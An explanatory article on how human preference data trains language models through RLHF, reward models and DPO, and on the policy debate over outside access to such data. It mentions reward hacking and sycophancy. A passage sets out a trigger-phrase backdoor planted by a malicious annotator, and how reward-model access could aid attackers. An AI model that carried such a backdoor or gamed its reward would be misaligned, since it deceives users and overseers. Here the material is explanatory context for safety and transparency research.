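# How human preference and feedback data shapes the behaviour of language models

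## What feedback data is and how training turns it into behaviour

Feedback data consists of people's judgements of a language model's answers, along with the prompts, the answers themselves and any details about the people judging. A language model first trains by predicting the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. This makes it good at continuing text, but it may continue a question with more questions instead of answering it. Companies use feedback data to make the model a better assistant, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare answers, a separate model (the reward model) learns to predict how highly people would rate an answer, and the language model then trains to produce answers with high predicted ratings. Companies keep most of this data private, and people disagree about whether outside researchers should be able to study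 it. Part of that disagreement is about how much a few tens of thousands of judgements can change a model.

### History

RLHF began outside language, when Christiano, Leike and colleagues (*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, 2017) trained simulated robots and game-playing programs on people's choices between video clips one or two seconds long. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip, a goal that is hard to write as a formula, from about an hour of such choices. In 2020 Stiennon and colleagues used the method to train models that summarise text. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022) then applied it at OpenAI to the whole range of requests that customers typed into GPT-3. They named the result InstructGPT, and their recipe became the standard one. Annotators preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model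 with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

### What one comparison records

The basic unit of feedback data is the preference comparison, in which a person picks the best of two or more answers to the same prompt. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries judged answers by 21 language models. One participant asked who the president of South Africa was. An older model named a former president, GPT-4 gave the right name with a caveat, and the participant chose GPT-4's answer.

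Other datasets record more than which answer an annotator chose. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a public dataset from the chip company NVIDIA, includes how strongly annotators preferred an answer and why. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) includes information about who the annotators were. In the table, the first four rows are the PRISM record, and the rest show what these two datasets would add to it.

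| Part of the record | Content |
|---|---|
| Prompt | Do you know who the South African president is? |
| Answer A | Jacob Zuma |
| Answer B | Cyril Ramaphosa, as of the model's last update, with advice to check a recent source |
| Choice | B |
| Strength of preference | Wang and colleagues: from −3 (A much better) to +3 (B much better), with no zero |
| Reason | Wang and colleagues: one or two sentences |
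| Annotator | Zhang and colleagues: an identifying number, age group, gender, education, political affiliation, ethnicity, country |

Much of this detail disappears before training. Three to five people judged each pair in HelpSteer3-Preference. Wang and colleagues kept the three scores that agreed best, discarded the pair if those three lay more than two points apart, and otherwise averaged them. They report very high agreement between annotators, but credit it partly to this filter, which removes the cases where people really differed. The strength of preference is often lost too. NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.data.hf_datasets.helpsteer3*, a short program that prepares the dataset for training, checks only whether the averaged score is above or below zero, so "slightly better" and "much better" produce the same pair of one chosen and one rejected answer. Lambert's *Preference Data*,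 a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, describes the same reduction in Anthropic's early work, where annotators had marked their preferences on an eight-point scale.

### Who does the judging

Paid annotators follow instructions. At OpenAI, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, chose them partly for their ability to spot harmful answers, and answered their questions in a shared chat room. Wang and colleagues used more than 6,400 annotators and required a relevant degree for science questions and work experience for programming questions. These annotators could search the web to check facts but could not consult a chatbot. Even careful annotators often disagree. The OpenAI contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

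People give feedback while using a product by clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down or by choosing between two answers. Lambert reproduces a pair that ChatGPT once displayed, with two answers so similar in content that a choice between them would provide little information. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down rates one answer alone, so training on it requires either a method built for single ratings or a way to pair answers. Some companies train on user reactions, and others only use them to see which of two models people prefer.

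Voters on Arena, a public site formerly called Chatbot Arena and LMArena, enter a prompt, get answers from two anonymous models, and vote for one or declare a tie. The site exists to rank models, but a developer who has the voting data could also train on it.

These groups also differ in who wrote the prompts, which probably matters more than the difference in pay. Arena voters and product users judge answers to their own questions, while OpenAI's contractors mostly judged answers to prompts that customers had written. Ouyang and colleagues concede that a contractor who only reads a prompt may misjudge what its writer wanted. But Lambert reports that John Schulman, one of InstructGPT's developers, has asked whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the replies. Someone who has just stated an opinion may favour the answer that shares it, which would teach the model sycophancy,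 the habit of agreeing with users even when they are wrong.

### From judgements to a reward model

InstructGPT's training began with GPT-3 learning to imitate good answers that contractors had written to about 13,000 prompts. This stage produces the starting model, which is the language model before training on feedback begins. Imitation alone has limits because good examples are expensive and qualities such as tone have no single correct answer. Judging which of two poems is better is also much easier than writing the better one.

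In the next stage, contractors compared the model's answers, ranking between four and nine of them for each of about 33,000 prompts. Ranking nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons. Developers often repeat this stage as the model changes, because judgements of the current model's answers are more useful than judgements of another model's.

The comparisons then train the reward model. Engineers take a language model, remove the final layer that produces words, and put in its place a layer that produces a single number, the reward *r*. To connect that number with people's choices they use a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

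P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If two answers have equal scores, people choose each half the time. A score gap of 1 means that people choose A about 73% of the time, a gap of 2 means about 88%, and a gap of 3 means about 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference in points predicts who wins. Adding ten to the score of every answer to a prompt changes no prediction, because only the differences between scores matter.

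Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible. For each pair, the penalty is −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). The penalty is 0.31 when the chosen response scores 1 point higher than the rejected one and 1.31 when it scores 1 point lower, so the adjustments come mostly from pairs that the model ranks wrongly. Ouyang and colleagues found that their reward models predicted the choices of contractors whose data was used in training 72% of the time, and those of other contractors 70% of the time. That is about how well one contractor's choice predicts another's.

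### What optimisation does to the answers

In the last stage, people no longer judge the answers. The language model answers about 31,000 more prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm (proximal policy optimisation, in InstructGPT's case) adjusts the language model to favour answers that score well. Without constraints on this training, the language model can drift into kinds of answer that nobody ever judged and that score well by mistake, because the reward model only approximates human judgement. Liu and colleagues list repetition, padding and exaggerated style as typical symptoms of this "reward hacking".

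Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. They measure the distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two models give every answer the same probability and grows as their probabilities part. The training target becomes

average reward − (1/β) × KL distance from the starting model

and this target has an exact solution. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, build their analysis on it:

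new probability of an answer = its probability under the starting model × e^(β × reward) ÷ Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. On this account, training takes the answers the starting model could already give and reweights them by their scores.

The number β sets how strongly training favours answers with higher rewards. Suppose the starting model gives a plain answer 90% of the time and a better-liked one 10% of the time, and the better-liked answer's reward is one point higher. At β = 0 nothing changes. The better-liked answer's share rises to 23% at β = 1, 45% at β = 2 and 86% at β = 4. An answer that the starting model would never give stays at zero however high its reward. Real training only approximates this solution, so the formula is better at showing the direction of change than at predicting how a particular product will behave. Ouyang and colleagues,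 like many others, instead use β for the strength of the penalty, so in their paper a larger β means that training changes the model less.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. Training raises the probability of each chosen answer relative to the rejected one. This works because the reweighting formula can be solved for the reward, so the logarithm of an answer's new probability over its old one, divided by β, equals its reward plus a constant. The constant cancels because the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the two rewards.

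### Why unintended features get through

None of these steps passes on the reason for a choice. An annotator may have picked answer B because it was accurate, but B may also have been longer, politer and laid out in bullet points. The ordinary Bradley–Terry fit uses only the texts and the verdict, so any feature that helps predict the verdict lowers the penalty, whether or not anyone meant to teach it. Lambert's lecture *On "Preferences" and Preference Data* lists some of what the single score combines: honesty, tone, format and length, as well as the annotator's culture and the design of the screen used to make the choice.

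Wang and colleagues describe an accidental clue in RewardBench, a popular test of reward models. The preferred solutions to its mathematics problems put the final answer in a box, while the rejected ones put it after a heading. A reward model could pass that part of the test by recognising the box, even if it could not judge the mathematics.

Optimisation can then amplify a small preference. Suppose people choose the answer with a bulleted list 62% of the time when two answers are otherwise equal. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this preference corresponds to a score gap of about 0.5. If the starting model uses lists in 30% of its answers, the reweighting formula raises that share to 41% at β = 1 and 76% at β = 4, even though people chose the answer without a list more than a third of the time.

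Shapira and colleagues prove that, in general, the change in how often a trait appears equals the covariance, across the starting model's answers, between having the trait and the weight e^(β × reward), divided by Z. So a trait becomes more common exactly when answers that have it carry more weight on average than answers that lack it. When β is small, this depends on which group has the higher average reward. When β is large, a few answers with extremely high rewards can dominate the average, so a trait that would become less common at a small β may become more common. The change also tends to be small if the starting model shows the trait in almost none or almost all of its answers, because training then has little to reweight.

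Feedback can teach a model about a preference only if the answers being compared differ in the relevant way. Zhang and colleagues imagine a user who writes about struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If the model produces only secular replies, adding more annotators won't reveal this difference, and a reward model fitted to their choices can't learn it.

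### Other training signals

Human judgement is expensive, and companies now mix it with other signals. One is AI feedback, in which a model, usually following written rules, replaces the human judge. The best-known version is Anthropic's Constitutional AI. As Liu and colleagues describe it, a model first criticises and rewrites its own answers using a list of principles, then trains on the rewritten versions. A model then picks the better of two answers, and these choices train a reward model just as human choices would. The method is cheap and can match human feedback on some tasks, but the judge's biases enter the data. GPT-4, for instance, tends to choose its own answers over others. Nobody outside the companies knows what balance of human and AI feedback the latest models use.

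A program can score some answers without a judge. It tests whether a solution to a mathematics problem is right or whether code runs correctly, and awards 1 or 0. Developers call these scores verifiable rewards, and the Chinese company DeepSeek relied on them to train its reasoning model R1. Verifiable rewards don't require estimating people's preferences, but on hard problems the model may hardly ever earn a 1 to learn from. They also can't measure whether an explanation is clear or a refusal is tactful, which is why Liu and colleagues treat them as a complement to human feedback.

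Written rules of behaviour affect training through the other signals, as principles for an AI judge or instructions for a human one, and their details affect the data. Ouyang and colleagues prioritised helpfulness during training, even for potentially harmful requests, but asked contractors to prioritise truthfulness and harmlessness when evaluating the finished models. The guidelines for HelpSteer3-Preference require annotators to skip any prompt that asks for medical, legal or financial advice, so a model can learn little from that dataset about some of the questions where a bad answer does most harm. OpenAI publishes a general statement of how its models should behave, the Model Spec. Lambert points out that outsiders can read such a document and test the finished model, but cannot check how annotators turned instructions into choices.

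## Who holds feedback data and what outsiders can see

Feedback data usually passes between at least two companies before training begins. An AI developer decides what it wants people to judge, and a specialist vendor finds the annotators. The developer ends up with the judgements but may know little about the people who made them. Outsiders see only a handful of public datasets and whatever companies disclose by choice or because the law requires it.

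### From contract to archive

Lambert, who has bought feedback data, says demand exceeds supply. Vendors favour large orders and well-known customers, and often discount the first batches to attract repeat business. A new developer may struggle to get data quickly, and anyone who wants annotators for mathematics or programming has to book them weeks ahead. Some vendors have delivered what they promised only after the customer threatened legal or financial action.

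Once they have a contract, the developer and the vendor agree on detailed instructions for the annotators, which set priorities and cover awkward cases. The vendor organises the work and delivers the comparisons in weekly batches. Lambert describes a six-week contract of about $500,000, which he considers small. The first weeks are mainly for calibration, and the developer expects to discard more of the early batches than of the later ones. By the fourth or fifth week, the new data should be visibly improving the model. If it isn't, the developer may have to keep collecting judgements of answers from a model it has little confidence in. Lambert thinks developers have probably spent millions of dollars on data that no final model used.

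This process can leave a developer with rejected batches, successive drafts of the instructions, and judgements of several versions of the model, as well as the finished training set. (Meta collected the data for its Llama 2 model in 14 stages.) An outside researcher who received only the final set couldn't see which judgements the developer had thrown out, or why.

The developer may not be free to share any of this. Lambert reports that vendors' standard contracts often forbid buyers from releasing the data. He ran into the problem at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, when it was buying feedback data to publish. In *Challenges operationalizing responsible AI in open RLHF research*, on the site Interconnects, he writes that legal discussions delayed some of these releases and stopped others. He also believes that the Llama 2 team wanted to share its training data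 and that lawyers prevented it.

Hugging Face couldn't fully check the annotators' pay and working conditions either. It asked for annotators in the United States, at a higher price, which Lambert calls damage control. A researcher may therefore need the vendor's records as well as the developer's to answer some questions about who judged the answers and in what circumstances.

A company that runs a chatbot records users' feedback clicks itself, without a vendor, along with the conversations they refer to. If it wants to share this data, privacy law applies. Arena's operator holds the votes that visitors cast on its site and has published several samples.

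### What anyone can download

The table lists the main open datasets. HH-RLHF (HH stands for "helpful and harmless") comes from Anthropic's early work on RLHF, and Zhang and colleagues built Community Alignment.

| Dataset | Who judged | Size | Information about annotators and instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic, 2022) | Paid crowdworkers, mainly in the United States | About 170,000 comparisons | No details of individual annotators; a paper describes the instructions |
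| Arena releases (from 2023) | Visitors to the site | 33,000 votes in the first release, more than 100,000 in some later ones | No ages, occupations or other personal background; voters decide for themselves what "better" means |
| PRISM (2024) | 1,500 paid participants from 75 countries | About 68,000 rated answers in 8,000 conversations | Each participant's background and survey answers about what they want from a model |
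| HelpSteer3-Preference (NVIDIA, 2025) | More than 6,400 paid annotators, with specialists for science and programming | About 40,000 comparisons | Annotators' reasons and the guidelines they followed, but no individual profiles |
| Community Alignment (Meta, 2025) | More than 3,000 annotators in five countries | About 200,000 comparisons | An identifying number, age group, gender, education, politics, ethnicity and country |

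Each release leaves something out. The HH-RLHF files omit the strength of each preference, so researchers can't tell a near tie from a clear win. HelpSteer3-Preference includes preference strength but omits the pairs that NVIDIA removed because annotators disagreed. PRISM and Community Alignment are the only two datasets in the table that let researchers link judgements to the backgrounds of the people who made them. For InstructGPT, OpenAI published the instructions it gave its contractors but not the comparisons they made.

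These datasets are also weak evidence of what a particular company's annotators taught its latest model, because they record people's judgements of other models' answers, some of which are now years old. They are still good evidence of how people judge answers.

Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model (one that anyone can download) comes with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. He names NVIDIA's HelpSteer series as the largest recent release made for models. No dataset in the table is a clear exception. Community Alignment comes with more information about its annotators than HelpSteer3-Preference does, but Meta released it as a research dataset, not as a record of how it trained a particular model.

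OpenAssistant may be an older exception, though. Its organisers gathered feedback from volunteers through a public website and released the resulting dataset. *Opening up ChatGPT* (Liesenfeld, Lopez and Dingemanse, 2023) surveyed 15 projects that aimed to build open alternatives to ChatGPT, and OpenAssistant was one of the two most open. Lambert may mean only more recent models, or may be applying a stricter standard.

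OpenAssistant was unusual even then. At best half of the projects in the survey shared the data from their reinforcement learning step. Liesenfeld and colleagues attribute the shortage to the amount of human work such data takes, and describe it as a serious obstacle for small teams. Some projects used text from other models instead. The Baize dataset, for example, was made by having ChatGPT hold conversations with itself. Lambert reports that many newcomers to RLHF now make similar substitutions, using AI feedback or someone else's reward model. So even when an open model's makers publish all their training data, it may contain little human feedback to study.

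### What companies disclose by choice

Since 2023, a group of academics has scored AI companies on how much they reveal about their models. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), gave 13 companies a point for each of 100 kinds of information they disclosed. A company earns three of the points by disclosing its main sources of data that people create or label for a model, the instructions it gave those people, and their pay, location and protections. It earns two more by disclosing which of its own products supply data and how users find out about this.

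These five points belong to a set of twelve on how companies acquire training data. IBM earned all twelve, AI21 Labs eleven, and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, seven. Google and Meta earned four each, Anthropic three, and Alibaba, Amazon and DeepSeek two each. OpenAI earned one, and Midjourney, Mistral and xAI earned none.

OpenAI's single point was for naming its web crawler and explaining how websites can block it. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, the scoresheet for the o3 model, includes the company's statement that the training data contains information from users and "human trainers". But OpenAI disclosed nothing about where it found those trainers, what it told them to do or what they earned. To get the point on working conditions, it would have had to disclose their pay, every country where at least a quarter of them lived, and their protections.

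The points are for descriptions, so a company can score highly without opening up its feedback data. It can earn the point on working conditions by stating that it doesn't know what they are. In the 2024 edition, several companies improved their disclosures about labour by stating that they used no human labour. Low scores also need careful interpretation. Anthropic didn't submit a report in 2025, so Wan and colleagues prepared one from public documents, and Anthropic then commented on it.

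The index also has a point for naming an independent organisation with direct access to the training data. The published scores imply that at least 11 of the 13 companies didn't earn it, because eight earned none of the five points on the properties of their data, and Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta earned only the one for disclosing the data's size. Some companies may give outsiders access without disclosing it.

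Between 2024 and 2025 the average total score fell from 58 to 41 out of 100. That fall probably overstates the decline in transparency, because Wan and colleagues replaced more than half of the questions, made others stricter and added companies that scored badly. But some companies did become more secretive. In 2024 Meta earned a point for disclosing the instructions it gave to people who created data for Llama 2, but it published no equivalent for Llama 4.

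Anthropic told the researchers that it withheld information to protect its competitive advantage and intellectual property. Google argued that disclosing details about training data could help attackers poison it by planting material that corrupts a model.

### What the law requires

Two laws now require companies to publish descriptions of their training data, though not the data itself. The European Union's AI Act applies to general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task, and companies must complete the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). California's AB 2013 has applied since January 2026, and *Civil Code section 3111* lists the required information.

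| Information | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgements of answers | Covered by name | Covered by implication, as labelled data |
| Amount of data | Broad size bands for all training data of one type, such as text | Number of data points, with ranges allowed |
| Source of commissioned judgements | A description in the company's own words | Sources or owners, and whether the company bought or licensed the data |
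| User reactions | A yes-or-no answer on data from user interactions | No separate item, but the company must say whether the data includes personal information |
| AI feedback | The models that produced it | Possibly covered, under synthetic data |
| Annotators' pay, location and background | No specific requirement | No specific requirement |
| Instructions to annotators | No specific requirement | No specific requirement |

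The European summary has to cover every stage of training, including fine-tuning after a model's initial training on text. Human judgements go under "other sources of data", where the examples include datasets that people labelled on a company's behalf and human data from reinforcement learning. A company that used such data ticks "yes" and describes it. The form sets no minimum length or level of detail for the description, so a very general one might be enough, although the Commission's AI Office can demand corrections.

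A company that trained on someone else's feedback data might not have to name it. HH-RLHF, for example, would count as a public dataset, and companies must list a public dataset individually only if it makes up more than 3% of their public training data of that type. Feedback datasets are tiny compared with the text companies collect from the web, so a general description would be enough. A general description would also be enough for a private dataset that a company buys ready-made, unless it is already publicly known.

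The European Commission says it wants the summaries to help researchers evaluate a model's limitations and risks. It also says it designed the form to protect trade secrets, including exactly how companies select data and train on it. For feedback data, the second aim seems to have taken priority. A researcher could learn from a summary that a company had used human judgements, but probably not whether 40 or 6,000 contractors made them.

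Companies have had to publish a summary for new models since August 2, 2025, and have until August 2, 2027 to publish one for older models. A company that keeps training a model on new data must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant. The Commission set August 2, 2026 as the start of enforcement, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

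AB 2013 does not mention human feedback, but its definitions, reproduced in AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024), count fine-tuning as part of training. A preference comparison is a pair of answers with a label, so the law seems to require a developer to include comparisons in its summary and state what kind of labels they carry. The developer must also give the period in which it collected the data and the date it first used the data. It must publish new documentation after any further fine-tuning that materially changes the system.

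It is uncertain how much detail this will produce. The law calls for a "high-level summary of the datasets" but doesn't specify whether a company can describe them all together. If it can, outsiders could be unable to tell feedback data apart from the web text that makes up almost all of the total. The law also doesn't define what counts as one data point. In PRISM, it could be one of 8,000 conversations or one of 68,000 rated answers.

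xAI has challenged AB 2013 in court. It argues that terms such as "high-level" and "data point" are unconstitutionally vague, and that the law would force it to reveal trade secrets. According to the Wikipedia article *California Assembly Bill 2013 (2024)*, commentators at the Institute for Law & AI think the trade-secret argument is weaker because OpenAI and Anthropic chose to comply, which suggests that a company can satisfy the law without disclosing anything commercially sensitive.

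## Three views on whether outside researchers should have access

These laws require descriptions of the data, which are the least an outside researcher might ask for. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes such descriptions from access to the data itself, which can mean checking whether a particular document is in a dataset, studying a sample, or studying everything. With feedback data, a researcher could also query the reward model to see how it scores answers, without seeing the comparisons it was trained on.

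Broadly, some people want companies to open their feedback data to outside researchers, some want companies to keep it restricted, and some think researchers would learn more by testing the finished model against its maker's written rules. Anthropic has made part of the case for all three views. It published feedback data in 2022 so that others could study it, argued later that year that such data explains little, and in 2025 cited its competitive advantage as a reason to withhold information.

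### Open the data

Training on feedback means deciding whose preferences count and how much. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) points out that economists disagree about whether different people's preferences can be added up, and that mathematical results going back to 1950 rule out any method that is fair in every respect. A reward model still adds them up, because it gives each answer a single number. Its designers have to decide whether disagreement between annotators is error or information, and whether a judgement about healthcare should count for more than one about food.

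If a secular reply and a religious one to the user struggling with a loss start out equally likely, and 70% of annotators prefer the secular one, the Bradley–Terry and reweighting formulas show that training at β = 4 raises the secular reply's share to 97%. The other 30% of people would then almost never see the kind of reply they prefer. If the company had recruited equal numbers of annotators who favored each reply, neither reply would have gained. People who want the data opened argue that choices like this affect everyone who uses the model, so the public should be able to find out who made them and how.

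Outsiders know a little about how two companies made such choices in 2022. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) report in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey of the method's flaws, that about half of OpenAI's annotators were Filipino or Bangladeshi, about half were between 25 and 34, and 68% of Anthropic's were white. OpenAI had also selected contractors partly because they agreed with its researchers' judgements. Other studies had found that ChatGPT models became more politically biased after RLHF, but the cause was unclear. Casper and colleagues knew of no public research on how the wording of annotators' instructions affects a model.

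A researcher who had the comparisons, the instructions and some information about the annotators could start to test the possible causes. They could train one small reward model on all the data and another without one group's judgements, then compare the scores. They could also repeat a company's published analysis to check whether they get the same results.

*AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback?* (2024) argues that studying the product from outside is a poor substitute for access, because companies keep changing their models without announcing it. The paper calls the result of current practice "ethical opacity", because companies leave the criteria for a good answer vague and don't normally tell the public who applied them. It adds that underpaid annotators have a reason to hand their work to a chatbot. A company could then be training on a model's preferences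 while believing they were human. Shen and colleagues add that querying a model can't reveal whether people consented to the use of their data or whether a company has reported its annotators' pay accurately.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024) make another argument in *The ShareLM Collection and Plugin*, that conversations with a chatbot belong to the users who have them. Companies collect these conversations and use them to improve their own models, which leaves open research far behind. A fixed public dataset closes only part of the gap, because preferences differ between people and change over time. Don-Yehiya and colleagues therefore built a browser extension that lets people donate their chats and ratings as they go. It keeps each conversation on the user's computer for 24 hours so the user can delete anything private before it is published. The wider collection contains more than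 2.3 million conversations with over 40 models, mostly from datasets that others had already released.

An earlier extension, ShareGPT, collected more than 400,000 ChatGPT conversations, and 90,000 of them became a public dataset before the service shut down. Don-Yehiya and colleagues consider better tools for open collection a high priority. They cite *The Future of Open Human Feedback* (2024), which Don-Yehiya wrote with 19 others, including Hannah Rose Kirk of the PRISM project.

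Casper and colleagues give the most detailed list of what companies should disclose. They include each item because it could reveal a particular kind of risk.

| Stage | What the company would disclose | What this could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | The data that went into the starting model | Biases that were there before any feedback |
| Human feedback | How it selected and trained annotators | Malicious, unrepresentative or unqualified annotators |
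| Human feedback | How it chose the examples to judge and, if they came from a public product, how it guarded against poisoning | Unrepresentative examples, or too few deliberately difficult ones |
| Human feedback | The type of feedback, such as comparisons or scores | Feedback that conveys too little of what people wanted |
| Human feedback | Quality checks and consistency between annotators | Weak quality control |
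| Reward model | The training penalty and the treatment of disagreement | Distortions from treating real differences of opinion as noise |
| Reward model | Test results, including deliberate attempts to make it fail | High scores for the wrong answers |
| Language model | Test results, including for risky abilities such as deceiving people | Harmful behaviour in the finished model |
| Whole system | Internal and external audits, expected failures, and plans to monitor and correct them | Known risks that nobody is dealing with |

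Casper and colleagues expect such disclosures to show how carefully each company checks its models, help outsiders hold it to account, and let researchers track whether anyone is solving the method's known problems. A company could report most of the items without releasing any comparisons. Casper and colleagues suggest disclosing details privately to auditors where publishing them might help people misuse AI.

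Lambert made a more direct request in *Growing needs for accessing state-of-the-art reward models*, a 2023 post on Interconnects. He called on OpenAI, Anthropic or another leading developer to let researchers query its reward models. The post describes the reward model as a filter that everything passes through before reaching users. If a chatbot gives inconsistent moral advice, for instance, its reward model is probably inconsistent too, and researchers with access could check whether it is. The company would also benefit, because outsiders would find weaknesses it had missed.

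Lambert and colleagues say researchers with this access would compare the scores of potentially harmful texts with those of neutral ones, look for strings of text that score unusually high or low, and check whether rewording an answer changes its score when the meaning stays the same. Outsiders can already attack a finished chatbot and publish what they find, but they can't do this to a private reward model, even though the company may use that model again to train the next chatbot.

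The *Growing needs* post also predicts that this problem will get worse. Companies could treat a closed tab, a long pause or a click on "regenerate" as feedback, much as social media companies learned to use people's behaviour in a news feed. Users would then shape the model without knowing it, and outsiders would find it even harder to work out what the model had been rewarded for.

At least one developer has argued for openness. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) states that researchers alone should not decide how deployed models should behave. It announced a plan to release the company's comparisons and suggested that such datasets could begin to set standards for behaviour. There is also a precedent in another industry, noted in *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), a report from the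 US government agency NTIA. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms and search engines to give researchers access to data.

### Keep it restricted

The clearest public statements of this view are in privacy notices and a lawsuit. The statements are about user data or training data in general, but the arguments also apply to feedback data.

The privacy argument begins with what users have agreed to. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says the company may train on users' ChatGPT conversations unless they opt out. OpenAI doesn't train on temporary chats, and it trains on business customers' data only if they opt in. It also takes steps to reduce the amount of personal information in the data before training. Its *Europe privacy policy* commits the company to keeping users' information secure. Someone who leaves the training setting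 on has agreed to let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its product, but might well refuse to let a university researcher they don't know read them.

Removing names doesn't fully protect users' privacy. A thumbs-down means little without the conversation it refers to, in which the user may have described an illness or a divorce. Even Don-Yehiya and colleagues, who want more open data, warn that nobody should assume a shared text is fully anonymous. They also tell volunteers that deleting a conversation after its release may achieve little, because someone has very likely downloaded a copy. Ordinary chatbot users, unlike these volunteers, have not been asked to accept that risk knowingly.

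Annotators have privacy interests too. The information most useful for studying whose values a model has learned is also the most revealing about individuals. A file might link one person's background to several hundred of their opinions on sensitive subjects, and an employer or relative might recognise that person.

xAI makes the commercial argument in its lawsuit against California's AB 2013. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes its claim that datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public". The company spent heavily on finding good data, according to the National Law Review, and believes that disclosure would give rivals the benefit. A news story on SoylentNews gives xAI's own example. If OpenAI discovered that xAI was training on an important dataset that OpenAI lacked, it would almost certainly acquire that dataset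 too. Even the size of xAI's datasets would help competitors work out what it was missing.

The Institute for Law & AI explains that xAI regards this information as property, which the US Constitution forbids the government from taking without compensation. A federal judge refused to suspend the law in March 2026, according to the law firm Jones Walker. xAI's appeal was still undecided in late November, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026).

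If a company has reason to protect the source and size of a dataset, it has more reason to protect the comparisons themselves. It may pay hundreds of thousands of dollars for six weeks of judgements, which a competitor could use for free if they were published. The files would include answers from the company's own model, already sorted into better and worse. With direct preference optimisation, the competitor could train on them without building a reward model. Lambert, while arguing for access, guessed that fear of this kind of copying might be one reason companies kept their reward models closed.

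Feedback data can also reveal a company's plans, because companies commission judgements on whatever they want a model to do better. If a company bought 20,000 comparisons of Japanese-language answers about tax law, rivals that saw the data could guess what it was about to sell. They would learn still more from the instructions to annotators.

The remaining danger is that people will use the data to manipulate models. Google's warning about poisoned training data applies here, and Casper and colleagues describe how an attack could work. A malicious annotator picks a trigger phrase and prefers the harmful answer whenever the phrase appears. The model may then learn to behave normally until someone types the phrase. Nobody knows how feasible this is in RLHF, but similar attacks on another kind of fine-tuning have worked with very few examples. An attacker who had seen a company's selection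 rules and quality checks would have a better idea of how to get past them.

Access to a reward model has the same problem, since the search for oddly high-scoring text that Lambert and colleagues recommend to researchers would be just as useful to an attacker. Comparisons about dangerous requests would show which wordings a company had trained its model to refuse, and so which it might have overlooked. NTIA lists weaker controls against misuse among the main risks of outside access, along with the loss of trade secrets and privacy.

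This view allows some access, but restricts it by default and requires a reason for each exception. NTIA concludes that researchers should be vetted before they see certain parts of an AI system, and that what they do there should be monitored and limited.

### Test the model and read its rules

Some people would compare what a model does with a public statement of what it is meant to do, and leave the training data aside. Their reason is that a person who follows bad medical advice from a chatbot is equally harmed whether the advice came from a careless annotator, a flawed reward model or an old web page.

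In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) argue against relying on comparisons. They say that publishing tens of thousands of human judgements wouldn't reveal much about a model's training goals, because "no one can feasibly understand or summarize the collective impact of so much information".

Bai and colleagues proposed writing the goals down instead, and trained a model to avoid harm using only about ten principles in ordinary language. The AI judge could reason in words before choosing between answers, so people could read why it chose one over another, and the finished assistant explained its refusals. They still used human comparisons to train the assistant to be helpful, but used no human labels to train it to avoid harm. Crowdworkers preferred it to assistants trained to avoid harm with human feedback. Anyone can read ten principles in a few minutes and object to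 any of them. Bai and colleagues also argue that every developer has to choose some set of principles, even if it stays hidden, so it is better to make them public.

Anthropic's current constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, is much longer and gives reasons as well as rules. Anthropic treats it as the final authority on how Claude should behave, so any other training has to be consistent with it. Claude also uses the document to produce training data, including rankings of possible answers. The constitution is a better starting point for learning what Anthropic is aiming for than a large set of comparisons. Anthropic says that publishing it lets people tell which of Claude's behaviours are intended, and asks readers to remember the gap between intention and reality.

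OpenAI makes a similar case for its Model Spec. According to *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), a public target helps people tell whether a behaviour is "a bug or a feature". The company calls the Spec "an interface, not an implementation". The Spec describes the behaviour OpenAI wants and leaves out the training recipe, because the recipe may change while the goal stays the same. It usually describes behaviour that OpenAI expects its models to reach within about three months.

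OpenAI also gives reasons why examining the training data might mislead. Different kinds of behaviour often need different training techniques, so feedback data would explain only some of them. No training process can cover every situation a model meets in use. A model can also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave unexpectedly in a new situation. An outsider who had read every comparison would still have to test the model to detect this problem. OpenAI has put the Spec in the public domain and released a set of tests, Model Spec Evals, that covers as many of the Spec's statements as possible.

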